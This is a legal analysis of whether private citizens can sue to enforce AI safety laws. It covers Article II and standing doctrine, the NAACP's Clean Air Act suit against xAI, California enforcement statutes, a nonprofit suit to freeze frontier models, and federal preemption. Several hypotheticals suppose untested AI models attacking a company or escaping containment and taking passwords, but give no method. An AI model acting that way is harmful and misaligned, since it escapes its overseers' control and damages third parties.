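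*Gwaltney* offers the department a better example. Suppose the EPA agrees not to seek penalties from a polluter if it installs expensive equipment that the law does not require. If citizens could later sue for those penalties, companies would have little reason to make such deals. The Court used this example to explain why citizens should not sue over wholly past violations. Similarly, an agency might forgive an AI developer's late safety framework if the developer agreed to let outsiders test its next model. A private suit for the forgiven penalty would make other developers less willing to cooperate.

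In the appeals cases that the department cited, officials had typically obtained something from the defendant, such as a settlement or a court order, but in the xAI case they have obtained nothing. The department answered that it had not failed to enforce the law, because it had considered the matter and decided that enforcement would harm the public. On that view, the diligent prosecution requirement makes things worse, because the president can block a citizen's suit only by suing a company that he thinks nobody should sue. Justice Scalia made much the same complaint in *Laidlaw*, calling the arrangement "constitutionally bizarre".

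The central question is whether the president's discretion covers only what his own officials do or also lets him decide that a law should go unenforced in a particular case. On the narrower view, Congress may give injured people a separate right to sue, while on the broader view every suit over a public penalty needs his tacit consent. The Take Care Clause fits the narrower view better, since it obliges the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. But in *Lujan* the Supreme Court treated this duty as one that Congress may not transfer to anyone else, and the present justices are likely to start from that position.

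The Fifth Circuit's judges divided over whether citizen suits intrude on executive power when the full court considered Baytown. Judge Jones, joined by seven others, wrote in a footnote that citizen suits had the "potential to usurp" the executive's role as prosecutor, and that the Clean Air Act allows them only with the authorities' consent. Judge Davis, joined by six, saw no Article II problem because Congress had clearly limited citizens' role and wanted them to enforce the Act, and because the United States supported the suit against Exxon. That last reason doesn't apply to the NAACP's suit against xAI, which the United States opposes.

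### What the founders' practice shows

The department says there is no founding-era evidence of private people suing for penalties payable only to the Treasury. The early informers collected some or all of the fine. Supporters of citizen suits can argue that if the First Congress could pay a stranger to prosecute, a later Congress should be able to let an injured neighbour do so unpaid. The challengers reply that the informer was pursuing private property because he owned his share of the fine, while the neighbour owns no part of the penalty she seeks.

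Scholars have argued about citizen suits and executive power since *Lujan*. In 1992, Cass Sunstein argued that the Constitution does not stop Congress from authorising citizen suits, citing informers' suits and English cases in which strangers could challenge official misconduct. Harold Krent and Ethan Shenkman replied the next year that Article II requires presidential control over people who sue for the general public, but not over those with an individual injury. The NAACP could accept most of that reply, since its case rests on harm to its members.

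The history of early federal prosecutors is the other main body of evidence. Congress created district attorneys in 1789 but did not put them under the attorney general's supervision until 1861. Lawrence Lessig and Sunstein took this as a sign that the founders did not think prosecution belonged exclusively to the president. Saikrishna Prakash answered in 2005 that presidents had directed district attorneys from the start, and Thomas Jefferson did order one to drop a prosecution under the Sedition Act. Both accounts can be true, because a president may give orders without a statute authorizing them. But a district attorney worked for the United States, so Jefferson's order does not show that he could have stopped an informer who had sued for himself.

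Judge Brown also had to follow a 2001 decision in which the full Fifth Circuit upheld relators' suits and held that Article II does not make litigation by the executive the only means of enforcing federal law. The department argues that the ruling depended on the long history of those suits and on the government's power to end them. Citizen suits date from the 1970s, so both points are stronger than the department's reading of the Clean Air Act.

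### Giving government power to private parties

xAI also relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which the government may not give its power to private parties who are not subordinate to a public body. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 law let the largest coal producers and a majority of the miners set maximum working hours for the whole industry, including companies that had refused to agree. The Supreme Court struck it down, objecting above all that the people with this power had business interests opposed to those of the companies they were regulating. Four years later the justices upheld a revised law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission decided whether to adopt them.

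The Court applied that distinction again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set the phone companies' payments. The Fifth Circuit had held the scheme unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 because the private company only gave advice, which the commission could reject. In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson doubted whether private nondelegation should exist as an independent doctrine.

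The NAACP would do badly under this test if it were using government power, because it is not subordinate to the EPA, and Judge Brown had held on 19 October that the EPA could not stop its suit. Her later conclusion about executive power therefore mattered a great deal. If citizen plaintiffs pursue their own claims, Congress has given them no government power that needs supervision. The government's proposed veto would have solved the problem differently, by making the plaintiffs subordinate, but she had rejected it and so could not rely on it to save the Act.

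Comparing citizen suits with the coal case makes her conclusion easier to accept. The coal producers wrote rules that bound their competitors, whereas citizen plaintiffs can only ask a judge to apply rules made by Congress and the regulators. The judge decides whether the defendant broke those rules and how much it should pay. Citizen plaintiffs do choose whom to accuse and on what terms to settle. That power can be considerable when the possible penalty is in the millions, but an ordinary plaintiff with a large damages claim has it too.

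### Why the answer depends on Laidlaw

Judge Brown's answer depends on *Laidlaw*, because the penalties redress the plaintiffs' harm only by deterring the polluter. Without that decision, the NAACP would still be suing in its own name, but for penalties that did not count as redress for its harm, and it would look much more like an unappointed prosecutor.

The department anticipated this in a footnote, where it accepted that the judge had to follow *Laidlaw* on standing, reserved the right to argue on appeal that the case was wrongly decided, and asked her not to extend its reasoning to Article II. The request has some merit. *Laidlaw* established that a plaintiff benefits enough from a penalty to have standing. That does not make the penalty hers in any fuller sense, since the same payment may protect thousands of other people and punish violations that never affected her.

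If the Supreme Court overruled *Laidlaw*, the Article II question would mostly disappear for penalties, because plaintiffs like the NAACP would no longer have standing to seek them. Requests for injunctions and Judge Brown's reasoning about them would survive, since an order to stop polluting redresses a neighbour's injury without relying on deterrence. The justices could instead leave *Laidlaw* in place but hold that deterrence, though enough for standing, does not turn a public penalty into a private remedy, which would end federal citizen suits for penalties.

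A narrower version of *Laidlaw* might help the plaintiffs on Article II. Judge Jones would have allowed penalties at Baytown for only about 40 days. A penalty for 40 days of smoke is much easier to describe as redress for someone who breathed it than a penalty for eight years of violations across an entire refinery. Supporters of citizen suits may therefore have to choose between larger penalties and penalties that are more likely to survive an Article II challenge.

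### The other challenges

The Associated Press counted four pending challenges to citizen suits in August. The best documented apart from xAI's is *Tennessee Riverkeeper v. City of Springfield*, in which an environmental group accuses Springfield, a town of about 19,000 people north of Nashville, of letting too much sewage flow from its treatment plant into a creek. The Pacific Legal Foundation is defending the town in order to challenge the Clean Water Act's citizen-suit clause. The foundation notes that this is the group's thirty-first such suit since 2010, and argues that unelected activists have repeatedly forced others to spend money on their defence. Two suits a year are too few to make the group a second EPA, but Springfield is a more sympathetic defendant than xAI because a small town pays for its lawyers out of local taxes.

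*W. Va. Case Could Be An Existential Threat To Citizen Suits* (Romine, 2026) describes a West Virginia case involving a variant of the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control all use of executive power. In Texas, the developers of two San Antonio data centres say that environmental groups have encroached on executive power by suing under the Clean Air Act, according to *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits* (Mehta, 2026).

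Vladeck writes that trial courts have so far rejected every Article II challenge to citizen suits. To interest the Supreme Court, the challengers probably need an appeals court to rule for them. Mississippi and Texas are both in the Fifth Circuit, where eight judges have signed an opinion expressing doubts. Tennessee is in the Sixth Circuit and West Virginia in the Fourth, so the appeals courts could easily disagree. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, told the Associated Press that he would once have put the challengers' chances close to zero, but that success is now "not implausible". His assessment seems about right for penalties. A ruling that also stopped injured people from seeking injunctions would be a much larger step, and the department's concession about private rights of action makes it harder to justify.

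### A president who wants a developer left alone

Suppose the armed forces rely on a model from the developer that skipped three containment tests. The company that one of the untested models attacked gives notice that it will sue under the example statute for the maximum penalty of $3 million. The president wants the developer left alone for defence reasons.

He might first ask the court to dismiss the suit, as the department did in Mississippi. But the example statute gives the government no right to intervene, so the judge would have no clause from which to infer a power of dismissal. She could not avoid the constitutional question through interpretation, and would have to either uphold the private suit or strike down the provision that allows it. The omission looks like a way to keep the president out, but if the case reached a hostile court, the private plaintiffs could lose their right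 to sue.

The president could instead have the Attorney General sue within the 60-day notice period and settle. One of the appeals cases that the department cited holds that diligent prosecution need not be "far-reaching or zealous", so a settlement for a tenth of the maximum and a promise to run the tests might be enough. A sham suit would not be. Laidlaw drafted the state's complaint against itself, and the state's suit did not count as diligent prosecution. The government would also have to publicly accuse a military supplier of skipping safety tests, which the president was hoping to avoid.

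He could also let the suit proceed and protect the defence interest within it. A $3 million penalty would not shut down the model, and the government could argue for a smaller one, since the judge may award less than the maximum. If the evidence included military secrets, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold them, which sometimes ends a case that cannot be tried without them.

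Defence needs would weigh more if the statute allowed injunctions. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won an order restricting the Navy's use of sonar in training because the sonar might harm whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, holding that the need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the groups. The government can make a similar argument in Mississippi, where Judge Brown has yet to rule on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continues. She has called national security irrelevant, but she was discussing the government's claimed power to dismiss the suit.

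The choice of plaintiff also affects the Article II argument. The attacked company is the best plaintiff, because a $3 million penalty for skipped tests is not wildly out of proportion to the cost of a serious break-in. A researcher whose study was delayed could seek up to $151 million for a missing framework, at least under Judge Davis's approach. After *Laidlaw*, one could technically argue that such a penalty redresses her harm, but the argument is not very convincing.

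The defence reasons make the president's case sympathetic, but the department's legal theory does not depend on them. The department told Judge Brown that courts may not examine why the executive wants a suit dismissed. A president with that power could end a suit against a developer whose chief executive had paid for his campaign as easily as one against a developer whose model guides missiles.

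## State AI laws in state courts

The Justice Department could try to end the NAACP's suit against xAI because the Clean Air Act is a federal law. Suppose California let private people seek the penalties under SB 53, its AI safety law, and the citizen in the opening case sued in San Francisco. No federal official would have a say in her suit, and the judge would not have to apply the standing test in *Lujan*. California's legislature and voters would decide whether she could sue, unless Congress displaced the state law.

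### Why the federal objections weaken

In 1910 Congress gave Arizona land to support its public schools, on condition that the state advertise and appraise the land before leasing it. Arizona later let mining companies lease some of it for a flat royalty without taking those steps. Taxpayers and a teachers' union sued in state court, saying the schools were losing money, and won. The mining companies took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

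Four of the eight justices who decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) thought that the plaintiffs could not have started the case in a federal court, because nobody knew whether higher royalties would lower anyone's taxes or raise any teacher's pay. But the Court found nothing wrong with the state judges having heard it, since "the constraints of Article III do not apply to state courts". The justices could review the result because the ruling threatened the companies' leases, which was a real injury to them. (The companies lost anyway.)

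This rule helps defendants on appeal. If a state court orders a developer to pay, the developer can ask the Supreme Court to review any federal question in the case, but a plaintiff with no injury of her own cannot seek that review if she loses.

A state court can hear even a federal claim from someone who lacks standing in federal court, as in the Arizona case, where the plaintiffs relied on a federal law. Justice Thomas observed in his *TransUnion* dissent that the majority had left such class actions to the state courts. If Congress rewrote the example statute to allow suits in state courts, that would deal only with standing, and a developer could still argue that Congress had given away the president's power.

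A state law avoids that argument too, because the president has no power to enforce state law. The Supreme Court held in *Dreyer v. Illinois* (1902), a case about a parole board, that each state may decide how far to separate the branches of its own government. Few states give a single chief executive control over enforcement that a private suit could disturb. Forty-three states, including California, elect their attorney general, who may sue a company even when the governor wants it left alone.

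### What state constitutions require

California's constitution has no "case or controversy" clause, as the state's supreme court noted in *Weatherford v. City of San Rafael* (2017), so the legislature may let uninjured people sue, but it has to do so clearly. A Circle K job applicant complained that the company's background-check form cluttered a legally required disclosure with other text. A federal judge dismissed his suit for lack of standing, and he refiled it in state court. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a California appeals court also found that he lacked standing, because it did not read the Fair Credit Reporting Act as letting uninjured people sue for damages.

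North Carolina's supreme court went further in 2021, holding that a plaintiff to whom a statute gives a right to sue need not also show an injury. After winning the 2012 election for lieutenant governor, Dan Forest had sued a union's political committee over a television advertisement that lacked the full-screen picture of a responsible official that state law required. The court let him sue even though he had no obvious loss from the missing picture. His case closely resembles a private suit over a missing AI safety report, where the plaintiff may also have no obvious loss from the missing disclosure.

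Texas courts apply much the same test for standing as federal courts. The state's 2021 abortion law let anyone sue a person who helped with a prohibited abortion and collect at least $10,000. That December a trial judge, David Peeples, ruled that the state could not award the money to people who had suffered no harm, or delegate its enforcement power to private persons. Objections based on standing and the separation of powers can therefore be raised under a state constitution as well as the federal one, and a legislature that copies another state's statute cannot assume its own courts will uphold it.

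The federal Constitution's ban on excessive fines also binds the states. The Supreme Court held this in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), after Indiana tried to keep a man's $42,000 Land Rover over a drug offence that carried a maximum fine of $10,000. A penalty that a private plaintiff wins would probably count as a fine if the state took most of it. The ban could help a small company, but a large AI developer would struggle to show that a $1 million penalty is excessive.

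### Missing warnings about chemicals

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any chemical on a state list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses that don't can be fined up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Any person may sue "in the public interest" and keep a quarter of the penalty, with the rest going to the state. The plaintiff need not have bought the product or been exposed to the chemical.

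As under the Clean Water Act, the plaintiff must give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if a prosecutor is diligently pursuing the case. She must also certify that she consulted an expert who reviewed the evidence of exposure. Once she proves exposure, the company must prove that the amount was too small to require a warning. A company that adds the warning within the 60 days still owes penalties for the days before, except for a few minor breaches that a 2013 amendment lets it fix within 14 days for $500. The manufacturer in *Steel Co.* could not have avoided penalties under such a law by filing its overdue forms.

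Private enforcers have sent more than 3,000 notices a year this decade, and some manufacturers have removed chemicals from products to avoid the label. The attorney general's annual reports show that most of the settlement money goes to lawyers' fees. Goldberg and Hansen warn about this pattern, but the fees also pay for investigations that the state does not carry out.

The state can still end a private lawsuit it dislikes by changing the rule the plaintiff is enforcing, without asking a judge to dismiss the case. In 2010 a nonprofit group sued coffee companies because roasting coffee beans produces acrylamide, a listed chemical, and in 2018 a judge was ready to require cancer warnings on coffee. The state agency that runs the list then adopted a regulation saying that coffee needs no such warning. The companies won, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2022. The Justice Department,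 by contrast, has asked for the power to stop the NAACP's suit without any change to the Clean Air Act.

An AI law on this model would give the citizen in the opening case standing even if she had suffered no loss, because a missing safety report, like a missing warning, is information that a company owed to the public. But at $2,500 a day, the penalty for publishing a framework 151 days late would be $377,500, which is far too little to deter a large developer. She would receive a quarter of it, or $94,375.

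### Workers who sue for the state

California's Private Attorneys General Act, in force since 2004, responded to a complaint that the state had too few labour inspectors. It lets a worker who has suffered a breach of the labour code sue, on behalf of co-workers as well, for the civil penalty that the state agency could have sought. The usual penalty is $100 for each worker in each pay period. The worker must first notify the agency, which then has about two months to take over the case.

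Employers complained of suits over trivial errors on payslips, and business groups put a measure to repeal the act on the November 2024 ballot but withdrew it that summer in return for a compromise. The compromise raised the workers' share of the penalties from 25 to 35 percent. In most cases a worker may now sue only over the kinds of breach she has personally suffered. An employer owes at most 15 percent of the penalty if it took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice, and at most 30 percent if it took them within 60 days afterwards.

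Those caps fall between the outcomes under *Steel Co.*, where fixing the breach before the suit defeated the private claim, and Proposition 65, where it usually does not. If the cap were 30 percent and standing were not a problem, the developer that published its framework 149 days late, just before the suit, could owe up to $44.7 million of the $149 million maximum.

In an argument much like xAI's, an employers' group, the California Business and Industrial Alliance, claimed that California's Private Attorneys General Act let private plaintiffs use the state's power without enough supervision. A state appeals court rejected the challenge in *California Business & Industrial Alliance v. Becerra* (2022). It followed *Iskanian v. CLS Transportation* (2014), in which the California Supreme Court had reasoned that the same objection would defeat every qui tam law. California's test is more forgiving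 than the one the challengers propose under Article II, since a statute fails only if it defeats or materially impairs another branch's core functions. An agency that receives notice of each case and may act first loses very little power. The decision is close to the best authority California has for private AI enforcement, although a court might be more comfortable with enforcement by a worker who suffered the breach than by someone it did not affect.

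The Private Attorneys General Act may already apply to part of SB 53. The legislature put SB 53's protections for AI safety staff in the labour code, including a duty to tell those employees about their rights, and the act sets a penalty for labour-code breaches that have none of their own. If courts agree that it applies, a developer with 200 such employees, paid every two weeks, could owe $520,000 for failing to give the notices for a year. But an engineer could not use the act to sue over a missing safety framework, because that requirement is outside the labour code and she would not have personally suffered the breach.

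### The Unfair Competition Law

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Until 2004 anyone could sue under it on behalf of the general public. One Beverly Hills law firm sued more than a thousand car-repair shops and restaurants over minor breaches and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to show an injury in fact and a loss of "money or property" caused by the practice. The measure's preamble refers to the standing requirements of the US Constitution, so Californians chose to adopt a version of a rule that, under *ASARCO*, does not bind state courts.

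| California law | Who may sue privately | What the plaintiff must show | Civil penalty | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 65 | Any person | A missing warning | Up to $2,500 a day per violation | 25 percent |
| Private Attorneys General Act | An affected worker | That she suffered the same kind of breach | Usually $100 per worker per pay period | 35 percent |
| Unfair Competition Law | A person who lost money or property | The loss, and that the practice caused it | None in a private suit | None |

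The law's private remedies are an injunction and the return of money the defendant took from the plaintiff. Only public prosecutors can seek its civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI relied on this law when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. The nonprofits want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

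The complaint accuses the companies of acting against three California policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, stopping businesses from creating public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. The plaintiffs need those policies because California courts are wary of letting judges decide for themselves that a practice is "unfair". In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a dispute between competitors, the California Supreme Court required a link to a policy declared by the legislature, and some courts have since applied that rule to other plaintiffs. The complaint cites the July attack on Hugging Face and the companies' own warnings about extinction. It also cites a state law that bars developers from using the AI's autonomy as a defence, Athrappully reports.

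The plaintiffs' standing depends on their claim, reported in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. In a federal court, *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* would probably defeat that claim. California's highest court took a different view a year before that decision, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna had threatened doctors who referred patients outside its network, and the association's staff spent at least 200 hours advising members on how to respond. The court held unanimously that an organisation loses money or property when it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as that time is not spent preparing to sue.

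That precedent binds the San Francisco judge. The companies can argue that it relied on federal decisions about diverted resources that the U.S. Supreme Court has since cut back, and that the voters who passed Proposition 64 wanted federal standards to apply. Only the California Supreme Court could accept that argument, so for now the companies would do better to examine the plaintiffs' accounts. A consumer group that took staff off other projects to deal with AI fits the Aetna case fairly well. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder task, because it exists to campaign about AI and has to explain what else it would have spent the money on.

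The plaintiffs face larger problems than standing. SB 53 requires developers to publish plans and report incidents but does not forbid them to train stronger models, so the companies will argue that the legislature has already chosen its policy. California judges may also decline to grant an injunction that would turn them into regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court left it to the state health department to check whether nursing homes had enough nurses. Deciding whether a new model is "more capable" than an old one is much harder than checking staffing levels.

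Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* pointed out the day after the filing that the suit is a request, not an order. The suit did not affect the companies' products, and Meta declined to comment.

Public officials are using similar laws without having to prove that they lost money. Florida's attorney general filed a complaint against OpenAI in June under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. In September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models share human values. If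 a court does restrict a developer under general consumer law, it is more likely to do so in one of these official cases than in a private suit.

### Borrowing a law that only officials may enforce

The word "unlawful" in section 17200 lets a plaintiff borrow another law by treating a breach of it as unfair competition. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a private company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children. Only prosecutors could bring charges under the criminal law that banned the sales, but the California Supreme Court let the suit proceed. In *Cel-Tech* it explained that a plaintiff may borrow a law unless another provision actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct.

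Only the attorney general may recover the civil penalty in SB 53. Under the cigarette precedent, that limit covers only the penalty, so a private plaintiff could still ask a court to order a developer to publish a missing framework. California's Consumer Privacy Act goes further and states that a violation of the Act cannot be the basis for a private suit under any other law. A developer would want to find equally explicit language in SB 53.

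Few people could sue this way, because Proposition 64, passed after the cigarette case, requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property. A hospital that spent $200,000 on its own tests after reading a false safety report would qualify, as would a company that had to repair hacked servers, if it could trace the attack to the developer's violation. Someone who only read about a missing report in a newspaper would not. A plaintiff who qualifies can obtain a court order requiring the developer to comply, but cannot collect any of the $1 million penalty.

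The Unfair Competition Law's borrowing of other statutes helps public enforcers more than private plaintiffs. District attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities can also sue under the law, and in *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020) the state's supreme court let a district attorney seek penalties for violations statewide. San Francisco's district attorney could therefore try to enforce SB 53's duties at $2,500 per violation even if the attorney general did not act.

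In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), New York's highest court refused to let customers use the state's general ban on deceptive practices to enforce a statute that gave them no right to sue. Private plaintiffs are therefore unlikely to be able to use that ban to enforce the RAISE Act.

### Moving the case to federal court and back

A company that faces a suit in state court may remove it, which means moving it to federal court, if the plaintiff could have filed it there. Companies often prefer federal judges. When the plaintiff has no injury, the move usually goes like this:

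1. The plaintiff sues in state court and alleges only that the company broke the law.
2. The company removes the case, either because it involves federal law or because the parties come from different states and dispute more than $75,000.
3. The company, having chosen federal court, must now show that the plaintiff has standing.
4. If it cannot, the judge has to send the case back to the state court, which lawyers call remand.

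A company normally cannot end a state-court case by moving it to federal court and then arguing that the plaintiff lacks standing. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), customers sued a car-park operator in an Illinois court for printing card expiry dates on receipts. The operator moved the case to federal court, which it could do because the claim rested on a federal law, then asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that nobody had been harmed. The Seventh Circuit ordered the judge to send the case back to the Illinois court and criticised the strategy as a waste of the courts' time.

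Plaintiffs may choose to plead a claim that only a state court can hear, as the Seventh Circuit accepted in *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021). Clearview sells a facial-recognition tool built on photographs gathered from the internet. Illinois residents sued it in state court for profiting from their biometric data, and limited their proposed class to people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation of the law. Clearview removed the case to federal court, and the Seventh Circuit sent it back.

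A lack of standing can come to light very late. A Walmart employee sued under California's Private Attorneys General Act, and Walmart removed the case to federal court. He won a $70,000 penalty for breaches of the state's meal-break rules, as part of a much larger judgment. Walmart appealed, and in *Magadia v. Wal-Mart* (2021) the Ninth Circuit held that he had no standing on that claim because he had not suffered the breach himself. It sent the claim back to state court. He had argued that he could rely on the state's injury, as a relator relies on the federal government's. The court disagreed, partly because California had kept too little control of the case for it to count as a traditional qui tam action.

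Plaintiffs whose suit is sent back to state court may lack standing there too. In *Muha v. Experian* (2024), a federal judge returned a credit-reporting suit to state court because the plaintiffs had no concrete injury. The California courts then applied *Limon* and rejected the suit for nearly the same reason. Plaintiffs under Proposition 65 avoid that result because the statute plainly lets uninjured people sue.

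The companies in the nonprofits' suit have little room to try any of this. At least four of the five have their headquarters in California, and a defendant sued in its home state's courts generally cannot remove the case on the ground that the parties are from different states. The companies could claim that the dispute depends on federal law, but they would then have to show that the nonprofits have standing, by defending the theory that the Supreme Court rejected in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. They have 30 days from formal service to decide whether to remove the case, so the deadline cannot fall before mid-December.

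### Congress could close the route

The federal government has tried several ways of overriding state AI laws, but Congress has not enacted any of them. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lawsuits can still lead a state to change its law without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Colorado act, and the state replaced it in May with a milder law before any court had decided.

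An act of Congress would be much harder to resist, since valid federal law prevails over state law in every court. The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives received it in July, would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill targets. California might argue that duties already in force are not "new", but that is hard to reconcile with a ban on enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

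The timing is also awkward because developers would have a year after enactment to publish the framework that the federal act requires, while the clause on state laws has no start date of its own and would presumably apply at once. In comments that Capitol Releases published, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

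The bill does spare "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers, including general consumer laws such as the Unfair Competition Law. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, June's Great American AI Act would also have preserved such laws, although its ban on state rules about developing models was broader, but would have expired after three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

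Because section 17200 borrows from other laws, what survives depends on what the plaintiff borrows.

| Claim in a California court | Likely effect of the July bill |
|---|---|
| The attorney general sues for an SB 53 penalty | Barred |
| A private plaintiff borrows SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law | Barred, since no valid state duty remains to borrow |
| A private plaintiff borrows the FRONTIER Act itself | Unclear |
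| The nonprofits ask for a freeze on stronger models | Probably survives, without SB 53's policy to lean on |
| An injured user sues a chatbot operator under SB 243 | Survives |

Borrowing the FRONTIER Act under California's Unfair Competition Law could let Californians who have lost money enforce it, even though it has no private right of action. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers borrow a federal banking law after Congress had repealed the clause allowing private suits under it. A plaintiff could also argue that the Unfair Competition Law adds no obligation when it only orders a developer to do what federal law already requires. The developer would cite *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which the U.S. Supreme Court blocked state-law claims that a company had lied to a federal agency, because policing such lies was the agency's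 job. The FRONTIER Act's enforcement provisions would help the developer, since even a state attorney general must normally notify the federal government and give way if it sues. On balance the developer has the better argument, unless Congress says otherwise.

The freeze suit raises a different difficulty. One clause of the bill lets states apply consumer-protection law to those who deploy or use AI, but only if it puts no obligations on developers about building or releasing models, and an order to stop training plainly would impose such an obligation. However, the nonprofits need that clause only if the ban on state laws covers their suit, and a freeze is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The bill also makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but that rule binds federal officials, not state judges.

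Trahan's planned rewrite would change most of this by letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Somebody would then have to decide which laws qualify. SB 53 is weaker than the federal bill in one respect, because it does not count each day as a new violation. If California adopted the federal duties word for word but let any resident sue over them, the state would argue that its law was more protective because more people could enforce it. A developer would respond that the law owed the public the same duties as before.

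## How an AI statute can be drafted to meet both objections

If Congress displaces the state laws, private enforcement will depend on how it writes the federal law. The example statute lets any person sue for a penalty payable to the Treasury, and together these terms raise both constitutional objections. Congress could change the terms one at a time, but most changes that would make a private suit more likely to survive a constitutional challenge would also make it less of a threat to the developer.

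### Plaintiffs who asked, or whom an incident hurt

Suppose Congress replaced "any person" with two groups: people who asked the developer for a document it had to publish and did not receive it, and people harmed by a critical incident.

Asking matters because the Supreme Court in *Public Citizen* compared the advocacy groups to people who request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Those people need only show that they asked for particular records and the agency refused. Congress could likewise give everyone who asks a right to a copy within, say, ten days. The developer would then owe the document to the researcher personally as well as to the public, and Justice Thomas's opinion in *Spokeo* is much more generous about standing to enforce personal duties. The Second and Tenth Circuits would probably still ask what she lost by not having the document, so the statute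 should require her to explain in her request why she needs it. Somebody who writes to every developer only to collect refusals would still be a weak plaintiff.

This change would weaken deterrence only slightly where the breach is a missing document, because anyone with a real use for the document can ask for it. It would weaken deterrence much more where a developer skips a test and no harm results, since nobody could sue. Late incident reports need a different fix, because the developer owes them only to the Commerce Department. Congress could add a duty to warn victims directly, as all fifty states already do for stolen personal data. A company that learned ten days late that an escaped model had its passwords could then sue over a warning that the developer owed to it.

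The narrower clause also weakens the Article II objection, because Krent and Shenkman objected only to people who sue for the general public without an individual injury. But the penalty would still go to the Treasury, so the Justice Department could argue that the plaintiff was doing a prosecutor's job.

### Breaches that last until the developer repairs them

The example statute already counts each day of a breach, but this helps a plaintiff only while something required remains undone. The Fourth Circuit dealt with a similar problem in *Sasser v. EPA* (1993), where it held that a landowner who had put fill in a wetland without a permit committed a further violation on each day he left it there.

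Congress could write AI duties in the same way. It could forbid a developer to keep a model available without having run a containment test, instead of requiring the test before release. A developer that skipped the test would then breach the statute every day the model stayed available. The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July takes this approach to disclosure. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which lists details such as their owners and contact information, and sets a penalty of $10,000 for each day of noncompliance.

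A late incident report is harder to turn into a continuing breach, because the duty ends when the report arrives. Congress could also require the developer to publish an account of the delay and of what it has changed since, and treat the breach as continuing until it does. Congress could not just declare that a finished breach is still going on, because *TransUnion* does not let it create an injury by statute. To have standing, the plaintiff would also need some use for the account. Congress could also shorten the notice period, as the Clean Water Act does for some toxic discharges, which citizens can sue over as soon as they have given notice instead of waiting 60 days.

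These changes mean that more breaches are still ongoing when the suit begins, as *Laidlaw* requires. They also make the penalties larger, which is harder to defend under Article II. An untested model on sale for 200 days would expose its developer to a $200 million penalty, which is hard to describe as redress for one attacked company. A lower daily rate would be easier to defend. At $50,000 a day, the developer that gained $7.7 million by cutting a corner would lose all of it after 154 days, if it were certain to pay the penalty.

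### Money for the plaintiff

Congress could replace the private claim for penalties with statutory damages for injured people. That would solve the redress problem, because the money would go to the person who was wronged. A plaintiff could sue over a past breach, so a developer could not escape liability by publishing its framework the day before the suit, but she would still need a concrete injury. The Article II objection would also nearly disappear, since the Justice Department conceded in the xAI case that Congress may let injured people sue for damages.

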